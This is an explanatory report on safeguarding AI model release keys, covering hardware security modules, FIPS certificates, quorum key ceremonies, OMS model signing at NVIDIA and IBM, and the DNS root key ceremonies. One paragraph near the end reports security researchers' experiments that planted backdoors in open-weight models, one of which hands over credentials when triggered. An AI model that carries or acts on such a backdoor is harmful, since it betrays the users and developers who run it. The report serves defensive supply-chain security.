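# Hardware security modules and key ceremonies for long-lived AI model release keys

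## How release keys, hardware modules and ceremonies work

A release key is a private cryptographic key that a publisher uses to sign a model or program so that users can check that it came from that publisher. Makers of operating systems and firmware have kept such keys for decades, and some publishers of AI model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) now sign their releases too. A release key may have to last as long as people download and check the files, which can be ten years or more. Anyone who steals the key can pass off a doctored model as genuine, and a publisher that loses it can no longer sign anything its users' software will accept. Each extra copy of the key makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Few model publishers have described how they keep their keys, so most of the evidence comes from operating systems, firmware and the certificates that secure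 websites.

### From model files to a signature

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. If a single bit of the file changes, the digest is completely different, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature from a digest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce one.

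A model release usually consists of the weights, often split into dozens of files, along with configuration files and the tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases into something the publisher never shipped. So the publisher signs a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for a shared industry format. The user's software recomputes each file's hash, compares it with the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature.

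Ordinary servers do the hashing, so the device that holds the key needs to receive only a digest of the manifest, some tens of bytes long. Signing a two-terabyte model takes the device no more work than signing a short script. The signing step used by Linux distributors and firmware makers therefore carries over directly to model weights. However, the device cannot distinguish the digest of a sabotaged model from the digest of the real one, because the contents of the files cannot be read from a 32-byte digest.

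A publisher therefore faces two kinds of attack. In key theft, an attacker obtains the private key and can sign anything for as long as users trust the matching public key. The publisher has no record of those signatures. In key misuse, the attacker never obtains the key but gets the legitimate signing system to sign the wrong thing, for example by taking over an account that may submit releases or by swapping a file before it is hashed. The release team normally reaches the key through a signing service, which is software that receives release requests, checks permission and asks the device to sign. If the service's logs are intact after misuse, the publisher can work out what was signed in its name, and cutting off the attacker's access stops further signatures.

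### The hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device designed to create and use private keys without revealing them. Some HSMs are rack-mounted units, some are plug-in cards, and a smart card is in effect a very small HSM. The device generates the key pair internally and exports only the public key. A server can then send it a digest and get back a signature. An intruder who takes over the server can request signatures for as long as the intrusion lasts, but doesn't get the key. An HSM therefore protects the key against theft but does little by itself to prevent misuse.

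Servers commonly use HSMs through PKCS #11, a programming interface maintained by the standards consortium OASIS, whose *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* replaces version 3.1. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* explains that the application has the device carry out cryptographic operations and never sees the private key. A common interface helps anyone with a long-lived key because the key may well outlast the device and its manufacturer, and signing software written for one maker's HSM can work with another's after modest changes. Moving the key itself to another maker's device is harder because the protections against theft also restrict transfers.

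PKCS #11 attaches properties to each key. A "sensitive" key cannot leave the device in readable form, and an "unextractable" key cannot leave through the interface even in encrypted form. An older text of the standard, *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, explains that nobody can loosen either setting once it is in place. But if the operator creates a key without these properties and adds them afterwards, a rogue program could copy the key in between, so the same text advises generating keys in a more trusted environment than the everyday one. The interface also keeps read-only flags that record whether a key has *always* been sensitive and has *never* been extractable. An auditor checking for that gap should look at these flags rather than the current settings.

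A private key stored in only one HSM is lost if that device fails. The usual remedy is a wrapped backup, in which the HSM encrypts ("wraps") the key under a second key and releases only the encrypted copy. Another HSM with the same wrapping key can restore it. For keys marked unextractable, manufacturers supply their own backup mechanisms, which bypass the standard interface. Either way, a thief can't use the encrypted copy alone, so the backup's security depends on protecting whatever unlocks it, typically a set of smart cards that different people hold. A publisher that stores all the cards together loses much of the protection the HSM provides.

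Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes the casing of the IBM 4758, the leading commercial device of the early 2000s and the first to pass evaluation at the highest level of the US standard of the day. Its cover enclosed aluminium shielding against electromagnetic leakage, a mesh of tamper-sensing wires, and a solid potting compound around the circuits. The response to a tripped sensor depends on the model and its settings. Some devices erase their keys at once, while the Luna HSM in Thales' *Tamper Protection*, an older vendor manual, locks itself until someone with the right authority clears the event or resets the device. Erasing the keys gives better protection against a burglar, but mishandling the device during an office move can also erase them, which is one more reason to have a tested backup.

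### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers can't easily open an HSM to inspect it, so they rely on certificates. The best-known certificate confirms that a product meets FIPS 140-3, a US standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Accredited laboratories test each product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. The standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), defines four levels of security across eleven areas, including physical security, operator authentication, self-tests and key handling.

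According to a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), FIPS 140-3 Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds an opaque enclosure that shows signs of tampering, and operators must authenticate at least by role. At Level 3, the module must detect and respond to the opening of its covers, and operators must authenticate individually. Level 4 requires multi-factor authentication and extends tamper detection to an envelope around the entire module. A product with a FIPS 140-3 certificate need not be hardware. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists certificate 5581 for a Go software library at Level 1, with physical security marked as not applicable and a caveat that the certificate gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside. Users learn very little from a publisher's statement that its release key sits in "FIPS-validated" cryptography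 unless the publisher also gives the level and type of module.

Even a Level 3 or 4 certificate has a narrow scope. The standard states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure." It sets no requirements for the supply chain or the supplier's ownership, and NIST's *Validated Modules* leaves those questions to the buyer. An unsigned blog post, 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), points out that the laboratory does not examine the key policy, the people who hold the operator cards or the ceremony that loaded the first keys. The post also repeats a sales engineer's remark that over 90 percent of customers who buy such HSMs run them with certified mode off. That figure is hearsay from one vendor and weak evidence, but a certificate does apply only to a particular configuration, which the owner can change.

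The firmware is another gap. In *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a July 2026 essay on Unmitigated Risk, Ryan Hurst draws attention to several validated modules that depend on versions of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts a device and in some cases checks its firmware first. Hurst has compiled the public certificates into a searchable dataset. Researchers at the security firm Binarly had just found flaws in the ordinary U-Boot code that parses a firmware image around the signature check. The certificate records do not show whether a given product contains the flawed code, and outsiders cannot easily find out because HSM makers almost never publish their firmware. Hurst discloses that he advises Binarly, though his point about the records does not depend on Binarly's work.

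Many HSMs now in service have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* allowed US agencies to put these modules into new systems until 21 September 2026 and scheduled the certificates to move to its Historical list after that date. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) covered the change on the day. A Historical certificate has not been revoked, so agencies may keep using the module in an existing system after assessing the risk themselves, but they should not choose it for a new one. The rule does not bind private publishers, and it does not make an HSM bought in 2021 any less resistant to drilling. The change matters to a publisher that is buying a device now or has government customers who ask for a current certificate.

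A buyer who wants a key to last into the 2040s also has to consider quantum computers. A large one, if anyone builds it, would break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most release keys use. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 records under FIPS 140-3 in December 2026. Only 14 cover ML-DSA, NIST's general-purpose replacement for those signatures, and by his breakdown eight of the 14 are software and six are HSMs.

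### Offline root key, subordinate keys and the ceremony

A publisher can sign every release directly with one key, which may be enough for a small project. But a key that signs every week must be accessible to the release system, and if it leaks, every user must obtain a new public key through a channel the attacker does not control. A two-tier design avoids much of this problem. The publisher keeps a root key off all networks and uses it only to certify subordinate keys, which sign the releases. The only key built into users' software is the root's public key. To check a release, the software verifies the root's signature on the subordinate key's certificate, checks the certificate's dates and permitted uses, and then verifies the subordinate key's signature on the manifest.

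If a subordinate key leaks, the publisher takes the root key out of its safe, certifies a new key and revokes the old one, and users need not change what they trust. But revocation works only if the user's software receives the notice, and people copy model weights to mirrors and offline machines, where a revoked certificate can keep passing the check for years. Revocation can also invalidate genuine older releases, unless a trusted timestamp proves that the publisher signed them before the leak. If the root key itself leaks, no higher key can certify a replacement, so the publisher must send every user a new public key.

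Because so much depends on the root key, publishers and certificate authorities create and use it in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure with witnesses and a record. In outline, the participants check the seals and serial numbers of the equipment, start an offline computer from software they have verified, generate the key, read its public fingerprint aloud, make backups and lock everything away. Nobody can tell from a key how many copies someone made when it was generated, so outsiders have to rely on the record. Distrust's *Quorum Key Management*, an open set of ceremony instructions from a security firm, assumes that attackers can see every screen, log every keyboard and have already compromised any computer with a network connection. One defence it suggests is to pick an ordinary laptop at random just before the ceremony, remove its radio cards, and destroy it afterwards.

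### Three kinds of multi-person control

Ceremonies nearly always require a quorum, meaning that at least M of N named keyholders must take part (for example, 3 of 5). Publishers use these terms for quite different arrangements, and where a thief would look depends on the arrangement.

Secret sharing splits one key into pieces. In Adi Shamir's method, which Distrust uses, the secret is the value of a polynomial at zero and each share is its value at another point. For a 3-of-5 split, the polynomial has the form *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *s* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random. In a toy example, *s* = 9, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, and we keep only remainders after division by 17. The five shares, at *x* = 1 to 5, are 16, 12, 14, 5 and 2. Any three shares determine the polynomial, and therefore the secret. The first three give 3 × 16 − 3 × 12 + 14 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9. With only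 the first two, the sum is 12 plus the unknown third share. That share could be any of 17 numbers, so the secret could be too, and two shares reveal nothing about it. The scheme's weakness is that the whole key exists in one place when the dealer splits it, and again each time the keyholders rebuild it to sign. Whoever controls the ceremony computer at either moment can copy the key and later sign without a quorum.

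With a quorum that unlocks an HSM, the release key stays whole inside the device permanently, and backup devices usually hold wrapped copies. Each keyholder has a card or token that counts as one vote, and the HSM does not operate until its firmware has counted enough votes. The keyholders never handle the key, so a compromised laptop at the ceremony cannot copy it. But software now enforces the quorum, so a flaw in the HSM could bypass all five keyholders at once. Some installations need the quorum for every signature, while others need it only to start the device or restore a backup, after which a single signing service can request signatures for months.

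In the remaining arrangement, each keyholder has a separate, complete key, and the user's software accepts a release only if it finds valid signatures from, say, three of five listed keys. No key that could authorize a release by itself ever exists, and the keyholders need not meet or use the same equipment. The Update Framework, a design for software distribution, counts signatures in this way, and Sigstore, the best-known keyless signing service, models its own root on it. However, every user's software must store the list of keys and apply the counting rule correctly, which a verifier built to check one signature from one key cannot do.

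### A 3-of-5 quorum in numbers

Suppose that on a given day each of five keyholders is unavailable with probability 0.10, independently of the others. Signing needs three people, so it fails when three or more are missing:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

That is 0.86% of the time, against 10% for a single keyholder. Now suppose that over some period an attacker compromises each keyholder with probability 0.02, again independently. The attacker also needs three, and the same formula gives about 0.00008, against 0.02 for one key in one person's hands. On these assumptions the quorum is better on both counts, by a factor of about 12 for availability and more than 250 for security. Other quorums trade one against the other:

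| Quorum | Signing blocked | Enough keyholders compromised to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 6 | 0.006% | 0.57% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.000007% |

Distrust describes the same trade-off with two blunter measures. The "bus factor" is the number of keyholders the organisation can permanently lose without losing the key, and the "wrench factor" is the number an attacker would have to coerce. A 3-of-5 quorum has a bus factor of 2 and a wrench factor of 3.

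The input probabilities are invented, but the weakest part of the calculation is the assumption of independence. Five keyholders often work for one employer, use the same model of smart card, and have laptops that one administrator can reset. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shared cause compromises all five together, the total risk rises from 0.00008 to about 0.0011, or about 14 times as much. Going from 3 of 5 to 5 of 7 would then hardly help, because the shared cause would compromise all seven. Absences can also coincide. If each keyholder is away with probability 0.4 in the last week of December, a 3-of-5 quorum fails about 32% of the time that week, whatever the yearly average. Distrust's threat model assumes that at least one member of the production team is always compromised. If one of the five keyholders already is, the attacker needs only two of the other four, and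 the probability is about 0.0023.

A publisher gains more from making its keyholders different from one another than from adding more of them. Distrust recommends using two different types of smart card, so that one hardware fault does not disable or expose everything. It also encrypts the shares and keeps the keys that decrypt them on smart cards at separate locations. It encrypts the passphrases for those cards to keys that the individual keyholders have on their own cards. With duplicates, a quorum drawn from five people requires 20 cards. This equipment does not protect against misuse if all the keyholders approve a release by reading the same screen, because an attacker who controls what it displays compromises the whole quorum for that signature.

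### Keyless signing, the alternative

A publisher can also avoid keeping a release key. In keyless signing, the signing program makes a temporary key pair in memory, and the person or automated job logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which confirms their identity. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that login, the program signs the release, and a public append-only log records the signature and certificate with the time. The private key is never written to disk, and users later check that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Because the publisher has no long-lived key to protect, it needs no HSM or key ceremony. It instead depends on outsiders, and an attacker who compromises the login or the identity provider can obtain a valid certificate in the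 publisher's name. Users' software will accept that certificate only if it appears in the public log, so the publisher can discover the fraud, but it must monitor the log itself because Sigstore does not do this for publishers.

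## NVIDIA: signing model weights with a key the publisher holds

NVIDIA has signed every AI model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its blog post *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses its own private key instead of keyless signing, so this is a rare documented case of a publisher using a release key for model weights.

NVIDIA says in the blog post that it signs all the models it publishes, but in a white paper on the security of its AI Enterprise software, it says only that it has "started" signing and eventually aims to sign them all. The white paper may be older, and the catalogue marks each signed version with a badge. The difference still affects security, because an attacker who can't forge a signature can delete one. A missing signature is a warning to users who know that every genuine NVIDIA model has one, but if some genuine models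 are unsigned, users may assume they have downloaded one of those.

### From a folder of files to one signature

NVIDIA signs in the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which it developed with Google, HiddenLayer (an AI security company) and others in the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the accompanying open-source tool, model-signing, in April 2025. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the tool builds a signature in layers, starting from the files.

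1. The tool hashes each file, using SHA-256 or an alternative such as BLAKE2. It can also divide a very large file into pieces and hash each piece separately.
2. It writes the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest. Because the manifest includes the paths, an attacker can't exchange the names of two genuine files.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, an open format for claims about software. The statement has room for further claims, such as the contents of a model card (the document that describes a model), although the tool does not yet fill it.
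4. It signs the statement and places the statement and signature together in a small wrapper called a DSSE envelope.
5. It adds whatever the verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one file in Sigstore's bundle format.

The signature file is detached, so it sits beside the model files and leaves them unchanged. Every OMS signature is in the "Sigstore bundle" format, which can mislead because the publisher may not have used Sigstore's services. NVIDIA's signature files, for example, are named result.sigstore, but users check them against an NVIDIA certificate.

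Red Hat demonstrates the check on a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B. After signing the model and verifying it successfully, Red Hat deletes one configuration file and runs the check again. The second check fails even though the remaining files are unchanged.

### Which key signs the manifest

The kind of key the publisher chooses affects where the private key is kept and what a user must already trust, but not the hashing or the file format.

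| Option | Private key | Added to the bundle | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | In a file | Public key | The publisher's public key |
| Certificate | In a file | Certificate chain | A root or self-signed certificate |
| PKCS #11 device | In an HSM or smart card | Public key or certificate chain | The same as for a bare key or certificate |
| Keyless | Temporary, in memory | Short-lived certificate and log entry | The expected identity and identity provider |

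Keyless signing is the tool's default. To use an HSM, the publisher replaces the name of the key file with a PKCS #11 URI, which identifies the device and the key inside it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's package page, specifies that the key must use one of three NIST elliptic curves, P-256, P-384 or P-521. Publishers therefore cannot use this version with an HSM to sign with ML-DSA, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

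The URI can include the device's PIN or the location of a file that contains it. This lets a server sign releases unattended, but an intruder who takes over the server can also read the PIN. The publisher therefore still needs a separate signing service that checks each request before it reaches the device.

The certificate option supports the two-tier design described earlier. The root key stays in an offline HSM, the subordinate key sits in a second HSM that the signing service can reach, and the tool puts the subordinate key's certificate in each bundle. The user passes only the root certificate to the verification command, as in Maruseac and colleagues' example, so the command stays the same when the publisher replaces the subordinate key.

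According to Red Hat's description of the format, only keyless bundles include a timestamped log entry. A bundle signed with a held key therefore lacks the trusted timestamp that would let users keep relying on older releases after the key leaks. The publisher can reduce this problem by publishing a dated list of the digests of all its releases, which would also help outsiders notice a signature on a model that isn't on the list.

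The software is also new for use with long-lived keys. Its package page still classed version 1.1.1 as alpha in October 2025. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* describes Red Hat's own build of the tool as a technology preview, and some of that build's command options are already spelled differently from those in version 1.1.1. A publisher that expects people to check a signature in ten years should archive a working copy of the verifier with the release. The bundle is a text file in documented formats, so someone could also write a new verifier later.

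### A 131 GB release, from hashing to verification

One of the signed models in NVIDIA's blog post is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, listed at 131.43 GB. The post does not list the individual files, so suppose the weights fill 30 files of about 4.4 GB each, with ten small files for configuration, the tokenizer and the licence. Suppose too that the signing key is a P-256 key in an HSM.

The release server reads all 131 GB once, which takes a little over two minutes if it hashes 1 GB per second. This produces 40 digests of 32 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes in total. File paths and formatting bring the manifest to perhaps 6 KB. The server then hashes the manifest in its signing wrapper and sends the resulting 32 bytes to the HSM, which returns a 64-byte signature. The server uploads the original files with a bundle of about 10 KB.

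Hashing takes longer for larger models, and at the speed assumed above, one terabyte takes about 17 minutes. A publisher can wait that long once per release, but a company that loads the same model onto hundreds of servers and checks it each time has more reason to want faster hashing. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors hash too slowly to sign and verify models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their use. It proposes hashing on graphics processors and rehashing only the parts that have changed.

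NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains the user's side for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The instructions are part of the documentation for NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for running models. A container can use several versions of a model, so the user first looks up a 64-character profile number and finds the matching catalogue version in a file inside the container. The user then downloads the model, the signature bundle and NVIDIA's certificate from NGC and runs a command of this form:

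`model_signing verify certificate MODEL_FOLDER --signature result.sigstore --certificate_chain cert.pem`

The tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the entire model again and compares the digests. If anything differs, it stops with an error code, which an automated system can use to block the model from running. The NIM container compares checksums automatically but does not check the signature, so a user who skips these manual steps gets no benefit from NVIDIA's release key.

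The weakest step is downloading the certificate, because it comes from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled NGC could serve a doctored model with a new signature and a matching certificate, and verification would still succeed. Users can protect themselves by saving the certificate once and comparing any later copy with it. Neither of NVIDIA's walkthroughs gives a fingerprint (a short digest of the certificate) that a new user could check through another channel.

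### What NVIDIA discloses about the key

NVIDIA's blog post mentions a "private signing key" and a public certificate, and states that signing happens just before a model enters the catalogue. The NIM documentation covers only verification. The white paper's chapter on model signing explains the purpose of signing but doesn't describe the key. None of the three states where the private key is kept, which could be an HSM, a cloud key service or an encrypted file on a server. They also don't state whether an offline root key exists, how many people must approve a signature, how NVIDIA backs up the key or what users should do if it leaks.

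The three accounts also omit the certificate's issuer and expiry date, which anyone who downloads the certificate can read. Those fields would show whether a higher key has certified the signing key and how long NVIDIA intends to use it, but not how NVIDIA protects the private key. None of this is evidence that the protection is poor, but users have to trust that it is adequate, and thieves obtained code-signing certificates from NVIDIA in 2022.

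NVIDIA has published more about a separate set of keys that it uses for hardware. It uses them to sign files of reference measurements, which customers compare with the firmware running on their devices. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes three levels of keys for these files, in which a root certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies the signer for a product. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a page on the wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, reproduces one product signer's certificate, which is valid for 15 years, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2039. NVIDIA also runs a website for its device certificates, with sections on certificate policies and on reporting problems. NVIDIA therefore has experience with root and subordinate keys, but whether it manages its model-signing key in the same way is unknown.

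### Other publishers that sign weights

IBM signs its Granite models without a long-lived release key. When it launched Granite 4.0, IBM announced that it had begun signing all of that version's checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its product page, *Granite*, still advertises the family as cryptographically signed with version 4.2. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, users check for a keyless signature under an IBM address, which is confirmed by a login service that IBM runs. The instructions warn that the feature is experimental and could change in ways that break existing use.

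IBM runs its own login service, so it does not depend on Google or GitHub to confirm its identity. But its verification command does not specify a private Sigstore installation, so the tool uses the public Sigstore service. IBM therefore still relies on an outside certificate authority and log.

IBM's subsidiary Red Hat signs some models from the same family with a key it holds. It distributes them as container images, the packages in which server software usually ships, and its instructions tell users how to verify a Granite 3.1 image with Red Hat's ordinary product signing key. Users get the public key from Red Hat's customer portal and the image from its registry. An attacker would therefore need to tamper with both services to deceive a new user, but with only one if the user were following NVIDIA's instructions.

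Google (2025) argued on its security blog that machine-learning frameworks should eventually sign and verify models automatically, without changes to developers' training code. It has also helped build the tools. HiddenLayer reported that NVIDIA was already signing its catalogue models while Google was "prototyping."

It is less clear whether the main open-weight laboratories, such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI, sign their weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), detailed guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under OASIS, does not cover whether they do, and its only case study of a publisher is NVIDIA. The guidance is not presented as a survey, so this omission is weak evidence about those companies.

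NVIDIA and IBM show that signing entire model families is practical, but nobody appears to have published a count of signed models, so it is unclear how common the practice is. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and that many repositories offer only limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin, but it gave no percentage.

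### When to sign and when to check

CoSAI recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as possible after creating it, and no later than when they store it in a model hub. An insider could alter the weights between training and publication, and a signature made only at publication would cover the altered files. CoSAI therefore sees value in signing both after training and at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature shows which files NVIDIA put in its catalogue but not whether they match the ones that training produced.

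CoSAI recommends that users check a model's signature right after download and again just before loading the model into memory. Users should first decide which publishers to trust, then check that the signature belongs to one of them. Model hubs should verify signatures on upload and can reject a model that contains files its manifest doesn't list.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature connects the model's files to a publisher. At the second, signatures also connect the model to the models and data it came from. The third adds structured claims about training and testing that software can check against a company's rules. NVIDIA's public description fits the first level. In the Llama example, Meta trained the model and NVIDIA signed the copy in its own catalogue. NVIDIA's signature alone does not prove that this copy matches Meta's original, and the version tag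 in the NIM instructions indicates a fix to the model's tool calling.

CoSAI warns that long-lived keys could leak and let attackers sign malicious files, citing the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example. But that attack involved key misuse. The intruders inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company's legitimate process then signed the result. The same code would have been signed with a short-lived certificate. CoSAI still recommends OMS with any of its key options, including a traditional key that the publisher holds.

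CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only if the user checks the signature and has obtained the public key or certificate independently of that distributor.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid OMS signature proves that the files match a manifest signed with a particular private key. If the publisher has kept control of the key and its signing service, the user can conclude that the publisher released those exact files. CoSAI says this does not guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness. The publisher can add test results to the signed statement. Users can then be sure who reported them, but the results could still be wrong.

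Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model encountered its trigger in a coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. If the original publisher had signed the model, verification would have failed on either altered copy. But the signature would be valid if the publisher itself had trained the backdoor into the model or had unknowingly released a sabotaged version.

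The same article covers joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior." This means confirming which model they have before testing what it does, because tests on one set of files are weak evidence about another. They also recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. That seems sensible, although NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells products that include signed models.

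Many users run a quantized version of a model instead of the files the original publisher signed. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for example about 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes nearly every byte, so the original signature no longer applies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. They checked whether each repository recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild one of its files byte for byte. None of the 198 repositories with usable files recorded everything their test required.

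This result is partly due to Liu and Tsai's test, which required a record of the compiler and processor settings. Those settings can affect how numbers round, and GGUF has no field for them. In a closer trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one common type of processor. The publishers had not recorded enough for others to reproduce the files without a search.

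A third party that quantizes a model could sign its own version, but Liu and Tsai point out that the signature would prove only who made the file, not that the file is a faithful conversion of the signed original. They propose that whoever converts a model should sign a record of the exact inputs and settings, so that others can repeat the conversion and compare the results. For the most popular formats, it is simpler for a publisher with a release key to do the quantizing itself and sign those versions too. Each additional version requires another round of hashing and more storage.

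## The DNS root key: public key ceremonies since 2010

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Every lookup depends on its root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org. The root's key-signing key (KSK) is an offline root key that certifies the zone-signing keys, which sign that list. Software that checks DNS signatures has the KSK's public half built in.

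ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, has managed the KSK since 2010 through its IANA operation. Verisign, the US company that maintains the root zone, holds the zone-signing keys. *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) listed the rooms, roles and number of people for each type of ceremony before the first one took place. IANA has published its rules, scripts and recordings ever since, so outsiders can see how one offline root key has been managed over 16 years. A model publisher would use its own root key in the same way.

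### Two sites, two safes and seven crypto officers

IANA keeps the KSK in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and alternates ceremonies between them, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, one of the keyholders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides each site into seven tiers of physical access. Tier 4 is the ceremony room. Tier 5 is a cage that people can enter only from that room, and nobody may be alone in either. The cage contains an equipment safe for the HSMs and a credentials safe with deposit boxes that hold the cards or tokens that activate the HSMs.

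One safe controller knows the combination to the equipment safe, and another knows the combination to the credentials safe. Each deposit box needs two keys to open. The ceremony administrator, an employee, has the guard key that fits every box, and a crypto officer has the tenant key for one box. Crypto officers are volunteers from the technical community who are not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Each site has seven crypto officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate an HSM.

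Between ceremonies, an officer takes home only the key to a box, while the credential stays in the building. The smart cards have PINs, but a publicly documented policy sets every PIN to 11223344. The protection therefore comes from the locks, the witnesses and the tamper-evident bags. Before anyone leaves a ceremony, the participants seal each HSM and credential in a bag with a serial number and sign the bag. At the next ceremony, they can compare the bag with the log. The bags don't prevent theft, but they make it much harder to hide a visit to the safe.

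### Ceremony 60, step by step

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) covers a ceremony held at El Segundo on 11 February 2026 to certify the zone-signing key for April to June and bring a new backup HSM into use. The procedure sets the order of work for a signing ceremony, and the published script breaks that work into individual steps.

1. The safe controllers open the safes. The administrator and the crypto officers open the deposit boxes together, and the participants carry the HSM and the credentials into the ceremony room.
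2. The administrator starts an offline laptop from a prepared system image. For Ceremony 60, IANA published this image, a 614 MB file, with its SHA-256 digest, so anyone can inspect the same software.
3. Three crypto officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time. They must stay for as long as it is active.
4. The administrator loads Verisign's request from portable media. It contains the public zone-signing keys for the coming quarter.
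5. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash of the request, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, and the participants compare it with the hash of the file they have. The procedure also allows the software to check the request against the previous quarter's.
6. The HSM signs. The administrator copies the result to portable media and deactivates the HSM.
7. The participants seal everything in bags and return it to the safes.

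Reading the hash aloud in step 5 lets the people in the room catch a false one, which the HSM would sign. An attacker who altered the file in transit from Verisign would also have to deceive them over the phone. A compromised laptop could still display the right hash and send something else to the HSM, so the software image and the logs matter as well.

IANA divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days, and the HSM signs a separate set of keys for each slot. Every signature is valid for 21 days, so neighbouring ones overlap. If someone stole a zone-signing key, the KSK's existing signatures on it would expire within months at most, and Verisign could stop publishing them sooner.

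At Ceremony 60 the operators ran the signing program three times because ICANN was replacing the KSK. The first run followed the plan, the second was for withdrawing the new key, and the third was for keeping the old key after a withdrawal. In an account of Ceremony 57 published by LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a crypto officer explains that the team makes these extra signatures in case of an emergency. If the new key had caused trouble in May, Verisign could have published the signatures from the second run without waiting for another ceremony.

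The ceremony was scheduled to begin at 18:00 UTC, and the time stamps in the names of the three signing logs run from 20:06 to 20:18. About two hours of unlocking, checking and starting equipment therefore came before about 12 minutes of signing. IANA has published the draft script, the script with the participants' notes, the laptop and HSM logs, and footage from three audit cameras online. It also broadcasts ceremonies live, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites the public to watch and offers a few places in the room.

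### Activating the HSM and recovering a lost key

If both sites lose their HSMs, restoring the KSK is the job of a second group of volunteers, the recovery key shareholders, since the crypto officers can't do it. When IANA set up its original HSMs, it used secret sharing to split their backup encryption key into seven shares and gave one to each shareholder.

| | Crypto officers | Recovery key shareholders |
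|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 at each site | 7 for both sites together |
| What each one keeps | The key to a deposit box | A share of the backup encryption key |
| Where the credential or share is | In IANA's credentials safe | In a bank deposit box or similar place near the holder |
| How many must take part | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| When | At every ceremony that activates an HSM | When IANA restores the encryption key or issues new shares |

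Five dishonest shareholders could rebuild the encryption key but would have nothing to decrypt, because IANA keeps the encrypted backups in its equipment safes. A burglar who took a backup would still need the shares of five people who live in different places. Once a year, each shareholder must prove that they still have their share. Without that check, IANA might not learn that three shares were missing until it needed them, and the remaining four would be too few to rebuild the key.

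The thresholds fit how often each group has to act. IANA needs crypto officers four times a year, so their quorum must be small enough to reach even when a few are absent, whereas it may never need the shareholders.

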